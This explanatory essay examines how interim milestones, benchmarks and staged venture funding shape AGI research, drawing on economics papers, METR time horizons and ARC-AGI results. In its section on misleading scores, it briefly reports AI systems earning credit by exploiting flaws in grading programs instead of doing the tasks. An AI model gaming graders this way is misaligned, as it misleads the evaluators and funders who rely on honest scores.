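# How visible intermediate milestones shape funding and research direction in AGI projects

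## What is a visible milestone, and why do funders ask for one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Funders cannot inspect a finished AGI in advance, so they tend to judge a project by what it can show along the way, such as a game won, a robot that walks, a test score, or a proof.

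A visible milestone is an interim result that a funder who is not an expert in the work can recognise as progress. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reached a famous one in 1997, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone could understand the result, but its significance for general intelligence was much less clear. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers who thought that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field to single tasks and who wanted a name for its original goal.

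### AGI, demonstrations and benchmarks

Which milestones count depends on which definition of AGI a funder uses. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar test. A funder who accepts this test should look for paid work that a system can take over. Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind instead grade systems by how well and how broadly they perform. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold that a body adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for it, so a funder who shares their view could count a robot that cooks as progress without requiring one.

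*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another, so more evidence about its abilities will not settle whether it is AGI. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

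A demonstration is a staged showing of a system at work before funders, the press or the public. A company might invite investors to watch its robot clear a table. The company picks the table, the dishes and the day, and the investors do not see the rehearsals.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which researchers use to compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the goal without instructions. A score looks more objective than a demonstration, but interpreting it still takes expertise, because the result can depend on how the test is run. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the top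 that the test no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues find that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release, so an AGI project may well continue after several of its benchmarks have stopped being useful.

Research programmes differ in the kind of milestone they can offer. An embodied approach builds intelligence in a system that senses and acts through a robot or a simulated body. A natural milestone for it is the coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which a machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A formal approach builds or studies intelligence through mathematical theory, logic or machine-checked proof. For example, in 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's "universal intelligence" as its performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.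 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) says they chose the word "universal" because they thought human intelligence was far too limited a standard. Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence exactly, and a funder without mathematical training is unlikely to be able to judge how large a step a new theorem about it is. The coffee test seems easier to judge, but that doesn't establish that robots make research easier to fund.

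### The funder's problem

Someone who pays for research usually knows less about it than the person who does it. The researcher knows whether a result came from the central idea or from weeks of adjusting the system by hand, while the funder sees only the result. Economists call this gap asymmetric information. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 firms that had raised venture capital, which is money that professional investors put into young companies in exchange for part ownership. He found that the investors concentrated on early-stage and high-technology companies, where the gap is widest, and checked more often on firms in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. A small AGI laboratory whose main assets are its people and their ideas fits that description closely.

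The goal is also far away, and researchers disagree about how far. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while some leaders of frontier laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, also reached very different conclusions. A funder cannot simply wait for the final result, and has no reliable estimate of when it would arrive.

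A failing project can look like a slow one. When a bridge is late, the client can point to the schedule. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argued that AGI research then had nothing comparable. By 1942, they noted, physicists had a fairly clear route to an atomic bomb, with sub-problems such as enrichment and explosive lenses that separate teams could attack. AGI researchers had probably not even formulated many of their key questions. Without a list of sub-problems, funders cannot see whether a project is falling behind. Whether the idea is sound or hopeless, the project's leader will ask for two more years and may sincerely believe in it.

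Better-informed funders would still be uncertain about a good deal, and so are the researchers. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores that partners at one large, successful venture capital firm gave companies when they first invested and the eventual returns. That figure probably understates the partners' judgement, since it covers only companies they chose to fund. Still, among those companies, they could barely tell the future successes from the failures. Telling them apart matters a great deal, because about 55% of US startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns.

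### How paying in stages helps

Investors usually stage their funding, which means they pay for a project in parts and decide on each part after looking at the results so far. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* describes this as investing only enough money to carry the entrepreneur to the next milestone. The practice is as old as the modern venture capital industry. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) lists it among the principles of Georges Doriot, the Harvard professor who set up an early venture firm in 1946, and *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options* (Hillenbrand and Stafford, 2025) still treats it as a defining feature of startup finance. Gompers stresses that staging gives the investor the option to stop funding the project.

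To see what that option is worth, suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of a payoff of 800. The expected payoff is 80, so a funder who must pay everything at once expects to lose 20 and declines.

The funder could instead pay 10 for a first stage that ends in a test, and the remaining 90 only if the project passes. If 20% of projects pass, including every project that would eventually succeed, half of those that pass will succeed. The expected payoff is still 80, because the funder rejects no project that would have succeeded. The expected cost of the second stage is 20% of 90, or 18, so the project is now worth 80 − 10 − 18 = 52.

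The science and the odds of success haven't changed. The entire improvement, from −20 to 52, comes from the funder no longer spending 90 on the 80% of projects that fail the test. The project would be worth starting as long as the first stage cost the funder less than 62.

The result depends heavily on how well the test predicts final success. If passing has no connection with final success, a project that passes still has a 10% chance, and continuing is worth 80 − 90 = −10. The funder would stop whether or not the project passed, so spending the first 10 would gain nothing, and the funder would never start the project. The same is true of a spectacular demonstration that doesn't change the odds of final success.

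A test can also reject projects that would have succeeded. Suppose that only half the eventual successes pass, which is 5% of all projects, along with another 10% that will later fail. The expected payoff drops to 40 and the expected cost of the second stage to 13.5, so the project is worth 40 − 10 − 13.5 = 16.5. That is much better than −20, so the funder should go ahead. Half the successes are lost at the test, but the funder still has no reason to continue funding projects that fail it. Only about 6% of them would have succeeded, so continuing one has an expected payoff of about 47 against a cost of 90. The funder may therefore be right to stop even if a researcher is right that the test missed something. This matters for AGI because some researchers believe that a general system shows little until most of its parts are in place.

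A milestone is worth what the funder can learn from it, minus the cost of reaching it. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) illustrates this with a hypothetical project that costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so it loses $1 million on average. An experiment that has a 10% chance of raising the odds of success to 10%, and otherwise reduces them to zero, is worth up to $8.9 million before the funder decides whether to spend the $11 million. If the experiment costs only $5.5 million, the project is still worth trying at a cost of up to $45 million. The paper also gives a real example from nuclear power, where a test reactor can cost up to $4 billion, but cheaper computer simulation let investors such as Bill Gates explore new designs before anyone had to commit that much.

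These examples give the funder probabilities that real funders lack. Kerr and colleagues emphasise that with a new technology, nobody may know the odds or even the possible outcomes. The funder must then also guess how good the test is. A drug company can look up how often compounds that passed an early trial went on to work. Funders of AGI have no agreed set of completed projects to check a milestone against, so how much a milestone reveals seems a matter of judgement both to investors who follow others and to specialists.

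### Four jobs for one result

A milestone can inform the funder, reassure outsiders, help recruit staff and trigger a payment under a contract. The arithmetic describes only the first of these four uses.

The outsiders include later investors, shareholders of a parent company, legislators and journalists. Kerr and colleagues note that a test result has value only if somebody can act on it, so it is important that researchers can document it and pass it on. Outsiders also treat funding itself as a sign of progress. Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that a laboratory that suddenly sought and attracted far more money had probably found a productive use for it. No laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget at the time, which they took as evidence that none yet had a workable plan for AGI. This inference is reasonable if the funders had examined the work closely. But if they had only watched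 the same demonstration as everyone else, an outsider who counts both the demonstration and the funding counts the same evidence twice.

Recruits face a decision similar to the funder's, since a researcher who joins a young laboratory commits several years to it and often takes part of the pay in shares. Ownership of those shares can depend on milestones. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 venture investments in 119 companies and found cases in which employees gained full ownership of their shares only when the company met a goal, such as releasing a substantially improved product or winning approval for a patent or a new drug.

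The same contracts show that in almost 15% of the investments, and about 20% of first rounds, investors split the promised money into parts, called tranches, and paid only some of it at signing. The rest depended on later milestones. About 9% of investments tied money to actions, such as hiring a new executive or getting the board to approve a business plan, while about 3% tied it to non-financial results, such as completed clinical tests or approved patents. Hiring an executive is easy to verify but is little evidence of whether the technology will work.

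Only a minority of staged funding relies on such fixed triggers alone. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) distinguishes milestone financing, in which the investor must pay once the company meets conditions in the original contract, from round financing, in which the two sides negotiate again each time the company needs money. In its sample of 290 German companies, investors used staging in 70% of cases. Of the staged cases, 59% used only rounds, 17% used only milestones and the rest used a mixture. Investors who negotiate each round can weigh anything, including a hunch about the team, but a contractual trigger has to be an event that neither side can dispute, such as a patent filing or a working prototype. A condition such as "the method is starting to generalise" would be almost impossible to enforce, even though it would be far more useful to know.

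A result can therefore serve one of these purposes well and another badly, and the history of AGI funding has to be read with that in mind. Can anyone see partial progress toward general intelligence, or does a half-built system look much like a failed one? When funders pay by milestone, do researchers drop work that would have produced results later? AI laboratories depended on demonstrations long before DeepMind and OpenAI used game results to attract investment. It matters how that dependence affected their research, whether robots and virtual bodies have attracted money that theory could not, how formal work survived with little to show, and whether today's AI investors still attach conditions to their money. Aviation, nanotechnology, fusion and quantum computing also needed funds before they worked, so comparing them with AGI can help show whether it is a special case.

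## Can partial progress toward general intelligence be seen at all?

Staged funding depends on an unfinished project being able to show how likely it is to succeed. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suspected that the nature of general intelligence might prevent an unfinished AGI from doing this. Ben Goertzel was then building OpenCog, an open-source system meant to reach general intelligence by combining several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. He and Jared Wigmore wanted results that would persuade sceptics and funders, but such results were hard to produce.

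### The argument from cognitive synergy

Researchers can easily name tests of final success, such as fooling judges in a text conversation (the Turing test) or getting through university under the same rules as a human student. They disagree about which test is best, but most accept that goals of this kind make sense. Nobody has a comparable test for being halfway there. Goertzel and Wigmore listed some candidates, including the coffee test, answering questions about a story, and learning an arbitrary video game. For each one, some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others thought a program built just for that test could. The only way to settle the disagreement was for many people to try very hard over a long time.

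Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts from the cognitive synergy hypothesis, that human-level intelligence depends on many parts working together. If there were ten critical parts, a system with all ten would have human-level intelligence, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They did not believe in an exact list of ten, and they expected there to be many routes to AGI. But they thought that on any route, leaving out a few parts would reduce ability far more than proportionally.

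Synergy alone would make an unfinished AGI weak, but such a system might still be stronger than anything else available. So they added the hypothesis that, for any given task, a much simpler program does better than the six-part system. They called this "tricky cognitive synergy" and thought it plausible because a part that must cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. They had found this with OpenCog, where fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar one to work alone.

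If both hypotheses hold, the narrow program outperforms a partly built AGI on every test of partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They wrote that two-thirds of an AGI, like two-thirds of a brain, may not be much use, so a lack of impressive results need not mean a project is on the wrong path.

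The human brain is a poor example of a system that does almost nothing when parts are missing, because people with injuries that impair planning can usually still do a great deal. The brain does provide evidence of synergy, however. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented that planning depends on several processes working together, and that clinicians who find a planning problem often can't tell which process an injury has damaged.

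### An example with ten parts

These numbers are invented to show what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose a system with k of the ten parts scores 100 × (k/10)^8 on some task, and a cheap narrow program scores 20. The table shows the system's score with that exponent and two smaller ones.

| Parts in place | Exponent 8 | Exponent 3 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 22 | 60 |
| 8 | 17 | 51 | 80 |
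| 9 | 43 | 73 | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With an exponent of 8, the narrow program stays ahead until the ninth part is in place, and the last two parts add 83 points. A funder who checks after six parts sees a score of 2 and will probably stop funding the project. With an exponent of 1, the same six parts score 60 and easily beat the narrow program. With an exponent of 3, they still beat it, but only narrowly.

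So the argument depends on how sharply ability rises as a system nears completion, which is an empirical question. Goertzel and Wigmore had no measurements of this and said plainly that they had proved nothing.

Some progress is visible even with the steep curve. Adding a seventh part raises the score from about 2 to about 6, which a funder who knew the shape of the curve could take as very good news. In practice the funder doesn't know the shape, and a project that will never work could also go from 2 to 6.

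### Objections and replies in 2011

In an email discussion that Goertzel added below the post, Russell Wallace argued that a single test was bound to fail because AGI is about doing many different things. He wanted a test made of many tasks. Goertzel replied that the ranking would then depend on how the testers weighted the tasks, and that a "grab-bag of specialized programs" would still outscore an AGI until the AGI was rather advanced.

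Another commenter, Josh Jordan, suggested the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that compress a large text more tightly. The idea is that good compression requires good prediction, and that predicting text well requires understanding it. Goertzel accepted that a human-like mind linked to a compressor would do very well. But he thought that small gains would come from adjusting existing compressors, and that there might be no feasible steps between those gains and the dramatic ones.

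The AI researcher Richard Loosemore wanted to judge how a system had acquired a skill. He would take a coffee-making robot seriously only if it had a record of learning simpler skills first. Goertzel thought this was sensible but open to cheating, because a developer could program the final skill in advance and have the machine reveal it a little at a time.

Goertzel also made two concessions that weaken his conclusion considerably. First, he accepted that people who already believe in a particular approach can measure progress within it. But he thought it was hard to find a measure that required no understanding of the system's internals, which is what a non-expert funder needs. Second, he allowed that a wide set of unfamiliar tasks, kept secret from the developers, might defeat both narrow programs and grab-bags. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until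 they reached a critical level of completeness, then make "a large jump", and then improve steadily.

That prediction matters because without it the argument would shield a project from almost any test. If sound and hopeless projects can both go years without results, a lack of results doesn't count against either, and the leader of a hopeless project can cite Goertzel and Wigmore too. They anticipated this suspicion and insisted that they would love to have a rigorous way to test their software. Without the prediction, though, a funder would still have no early test to stop at and would again have to pay for the whole project or none of it. Loosemore's view was even worse for funders. He believed that a small improvement in behaviour can require a huge and perhaps unfindable change in design, in which case the researchers may be stuck without knowing it.

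### The 2012 roadmap

Goertzel was also one of twelve researchers who tried to draw up usable milestones. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012), a roadmap published in AI Magazine, grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. It places scenarios along the path of human development from birth to adulthood. They include learning video games unseen by the developers, attending preschool as a robot or virtual character, working through a school reading curriculum, joining a high school class, and passing the coffee test.

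Each scenario would contain tasks covering 14 areas of competency, such as memory, reasoning, social interaction and physical action. Adams and colleagues deliberately left these areas unordered. Researchers in developmental robotics often expect perception and movement to come first, while those who start from logic often begin with language and inference and leave the senses for later. A fixed order would have made one group look behind schedule because it had started elsewhere.

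They also let testers supply some of the missing abilities. In the high school scenario, the system receives a symbolic description of the classroom, and hidden human staff can recognise speech and gestures for it if necessary. This is a practical way to handle synergy, because a system that reasons well but cannot see could still demonstrate its reasoning.

The roadmap offered rough thresholds for progress. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the competency areas, in several scenarios, its developers could claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a rigorous measure, and that developers could beat a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", meaning a separate narrow program for each task and a simple rule for choosing among them. They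 suggested using a few dozen related, broadly defined tasks in environments that the developers could not know exactly in advance.

The roadmap's fractions count the abilities a system displays. If strong synergy holds, a project could have half its parts built and display none of those abilities, so it would score zero on the roadmap. The researchers also disagreed about which tests narrow methods could beat. The roadmap describes the coffee test as extremely difficult to cheat, but the year before, Goertzel and Wigmore had listed it among the tests that some researchers expected narrow methods to beat.

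### What language models showed

The most successful general systems since then have been large language models, and their progress has been fairly easy to see. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress with a "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

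A blog post, *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes, o3 nearly two hours and Claude Opus 4.6 around 12 hours. The horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

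The trend has held up well when checked, but the individual estimates are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Funders can have more confidence that the systems are improving than in any particular horizon estimate.

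Interim versions were also useful, which one would not expect from Goertzel and Wigmore's comparison with two-thirds of a brain. Ben Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist who thinks little of tests for AGI, called the models "definitely useful" in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* in early 2025, mentioning their ability to summarise data and write serviceable code.

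This is good evidence against the claim that every general system shows little until it is nearly complete, but much weaker evidence about OpenCog. A language model is mostly one large network trained as a whole, so no early model corresponds to a design with six of its ten parts finished. A design made of separate parts could still show little until it is nearly complete. But its supporters can no longer assume that this is true of every route to AGI, and a funder can reasonably ask why it should be true of theirs.

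The results also suggest that METR could see progress because its tasks range from seconds to many hours and the early models could already do the shortest ones. On a test made only of one-hour tasks, GPT-2 and several of its successors would all have scored close to zero, and a funder would have seen almost no change between them.

METR's time-horizon measure covers only some kinds of work. Its standard tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI requires that kind of judgement, the doubling time of the time horizon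 is little help in estimating how far away AGI is.

### ARC-AGI and the predicted jump

The ARC-AGI tests come closer to the test Goertzel said might work, because they use puzzles that developers have not seen. They also provided something like the long contest he and Wigmore thought necessary. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in which each task had been solved by at least two untrained members of the public. Over seven months, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best scored 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to results published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

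Tricky synergy implies the opposite, that the program built for the task will beat the unfinished general system. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the winning entry cost only $0.20 per task to run and large AI companies use ARC-AGI results to guide their development. Even so, a gap this large would be hard to explain by cost alone.

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, looks more like what Goertzel predicted, because the best score by a general system on its unfamiliar tasks rose from very low to almost perfect within eight weeks. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier system scored below 1% when the test appeared. The best published score was 7.78% on 9 July 2026, 30.16% on 24 July and 99.95% on 2 September. The September model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse in the standard set-up but still scored about twice the July best.

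Other measures of the same models changed much less. The OpenAI model that scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and its September successor scored 95.0%. If METR's trend held over those eight weeks, the time horizon grew by about 40%. A funder would have seen a dramatic advance by following only ARC-AGI-3, but a slight improvement to a nearly finished product by following ARC-AGI-2.

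A jump in a score can come from gradual improvement in the underlying abilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the test requires: exploring, building a model of the environment, choosing a goal, and planning. Suppose a system must get all four right to finish a level, and each succeeds independently half the time. It will finish about 6% of levels. If each ability improves to 90%, it will finish about 66%. The score rises steeply, as in the ten-part example, because the task needs every ability at once. The same system might show steady progress on tests of each ability alone.

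ARC Prize's analysis fits this explanation fairly well. Its staff had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. But they found that once a frontier system understood a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. They called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks.

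### A profile in place of a single score

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes measuring the abilities separately. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

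Evaluators would first give a system many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education or its equivalent, and calculate the share of these adults the system beats in each faculty. The resulting profile would have ten values, and a system could score higher than 99% of people in reasoning but lower than half of them in learning.

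The framework resembles the 2012 roadmap with a proper human comparison added, but it assumes much milder synergy. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks, not nearly all of them. They also judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how it works, so a collection of narrow programs could pass if it handled all the unseen tasks. That seems right for a funder who wants useful work done.

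Nobody can yet use the framework to check on a project. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and several faculties lack good tests. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 contest to create tests for the five faculties with the largest testing gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Even with a complete profile, a funder would find it difficult to judge how close a system is to AGI. A system that is strong in nine faculties but weak in learning could be one discovery away or many years away.

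### How scores mislead

All of these measures depend on systems earning their scores by doing the tasks. A system can sometimes get credit without doing a task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. METR looks for this with automatic searches and human reviewers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours. These tasks separate the best systems, and a funder who sees only a company's own figures has no such reviewers to catch false successes.

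Developers may also have seen a benchmark's questions before testing a model on them. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of questions that take professional mathematicians hours. Science News reports that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and had access to its data while developing o3. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the model on the questions, but outsiders could not rule that out from the score.

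Selective reporting can inflate a score even when every result is genuine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, let some large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points above its true level on average, and a funder who saw only that score would mistake luck for progress.

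A score alone also doesn't show how much it cost to achieve. When o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test, computing cost about $30 per task in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in another. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained to Science News that developers often publish a single accuracy figure for a benchmark without showing which kinds of question the model got wrong. A funder can ask for that breakdown, along with the cost and the number of versions tested, without being an expert in AI.

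### What would change researchers' minds

People who build these systems look for somewhat different signs. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and asked what evidence would considerably change their views about whether AI could automate AI research. Automating AI research is a narrower goal than AGI, though many of the researchers saw it as a decisive step. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the answers are more useful as a list of ideas than as a survey of the field.

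Coding was the most common answer, given in eight interviews. A professor in China wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code with no errors. A researcher at a leading AI company was watching for a 40-hour time horizon, and guessed that it would take five more doublings at about four months each, which pointed to the spring of 2027. If Faisal's report is right, a model reached that horizon by November 2026.

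Existence proofs came up in five interviews. An existence proof is a single demonstration that a system can do something, even if it can't do it reliably. One researcher gave the example of an AI that trained a small language model almost entirely by itself, and called this "a very legible sign". A doctoral student set a harder condition, which was that an AI would have to propose a new method for the later stages of training and verify that it worked on a large model. Another researcher would be more convinced by models that could judge whether a research idea was good, including in fields they had not trained on. METR's results on judgement suggest that models are still some way from being able to do this.

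The researchers interpreted the existing evidence differently. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Goertzel and Wigmore had noticed the same kind of disagreement in 2011, when one researcher considered a test decisive and another thought a narrow program could beat it.

Some researchers wanted to measure directly how much AI speeds up research inside the companies, instead of relying on proxies, and METR has now attempted this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic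 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outside investors therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

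## Does paying for research by milestone change which research gets done?

Researchers may choose a different project if they know their funding depends on passing a test. The basic case for staged funding leaves this out because it assumes the project is fixed. If the next payment depends on a benchmark score in twelve months, a laboratory with a slow but promising idea has a reason to drop it and tune a method that already works. Staging could then save money on hopeless projects but also leave fewer good ones to fund.

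Most of the evidence comes from medicine and energy, where funders have records of hundreds or thousands of projects. Some of it should carry over to AGI research, but some depends on patents, drug regulation or other conditions that AGI laboratories don't face.

### Why rewards for early success favour known methods

Suppose a researcher has two years and a choice of methods. The known method succeeds half the time, and each success is worth 100, so using it in both years yields 100 on average. The new method has only a 30% chance of succeeding in the first year, again for 100. If it works, it will yield 300 in the second year, and if it fails, the researcher can go back to the known method. Trying the new method yields 30 on average in the first year. The second year adds 90 from the 30% chance of 300 and 35 from the 70% chance of returning to the known method, for a total of 155.

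The funder should want the researcher to try the new method. But a researcher whose pay depends only on first-year success will choose the known method, because it gives a 50% chance of being paid, compared with 30% for the new one. A bigger bonus makes the known method even more attractive.

Paying the researcher 10% of the output from both years would solve this, since the researcher would then earn an average of 15.5 from the new method and 10 from the known one. The problem returns if the funder ends the project after a failed first year. The new method now yields 120 in total and the known one 75, so the researcher's share is 12 from the new method and 7.5 from the known one. Suppose that keeping the laboratory open for a second year is worth another 30 to the researcher. The chance of that is 50% with the known method and 30% with the new one, which raises the researcher's totals to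 22.5 and 21. The researcher therefore chooses the known method, even though the funder would still do much better with the new one.

This example simplifies a model from Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011). The funder sees successes and failures but not which method the researcher used, and the researcher can also choose not to work. Manso derives the cheapest payment scheme that makes exploration (trying a method whose worth is unknown) worthwhile for the researcher. The scheme pays nothing for success in the first period, because early success is more likely with the known method. It pays for success after an early failure, and for two successes in a row. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

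The scheme may even pay for early failure. Suppose the known method has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, while the new one has a 30% chance at first and a 90% chance after a success. The chance of two successes in a row is 25% with the known method and 27% with the new one, so two successes are almost no evidence that the researcher tried the new method. An early failure is better evidence, because it happens 70% of the time with the new method and 50% with the known one. Paying for failure alone would encourage idleness, so Manso combines it with a reward for later success.

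Contract length also affects whether people try new methods. A series of short contracts, each paying for current results, works as well as one long contract for getting people to repeat a known method. Getting them to explore a new one always costs the funder more with short contracts, and if the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get them to try it. Venture investors who negotiate each round separately offer something close to a series of short contracts, though founders' shares partly offset this because their value depends on how the company eventually does.

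Under Manso's model, it can still make sense for funders to use interim results and to stop some projects. The threat of stopping discourages both idleness and exploration, so whether it helps depends on whether the researcher is more tempted to do nothing or to stick with a safe method. Timely feedback is also essential to exploration, because a researcher who learns early that an idea is failing can move on. The harm comes from making pay or the project's survival depend on an early result that a safer method is more likely to produce.

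### Measured work and window dressing

Milestones can also distort research when nobody is choosing between an old method and a new one. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with a model in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer measures performance on each. Manso explains that paying more for one task draws attention away from the others, so paying for performance may not be the best policy.

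If an AGI laboratory's next payment depends on how often its robot clears a table, its staff have less reason to investigate strange failures, document their code, or work on a learning method that might help in three years. If the funder cannot measure that other work, a fixed salary may produce better research than a bonus for clearing tables. The argument depends only on tasks competing for time and some being easier to measure than others, so it should apply to AGI research at least as well as to medicine.

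A team can also put its effort into making results look good. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modelled an investor who pays in stages and can abandon the project. The option to stop makes staged funding valuable, but it also gives the entrepreneur a reason for window dressing, which means improving the appearance of short-term results at the expense of the project's final value, so that the investor is less likely to pull out. In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they found that the entrepreneur always manipulates the results under an ordinary mixture of debt and equity.

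Cornelli and Yosha propose discouraging exaggerated results with convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Exaggeration still makes the investor less likely to close the project, but it also makes the investor more likely to take shares, which reduces the entrepreneur's profit. This could work for an AGI startup, but a university group on a government grant has no shares to give up. The model shows why entrepreneurs have a motive to exaggerate results, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

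### A laboratory test of the exploration model

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the exploration model in experiments with 379 people at Harvard Business School. In the main experiment, each player ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, the colour of the drink and the amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager described a fairly good strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but moving there paid off only if the player also changed several other settings.

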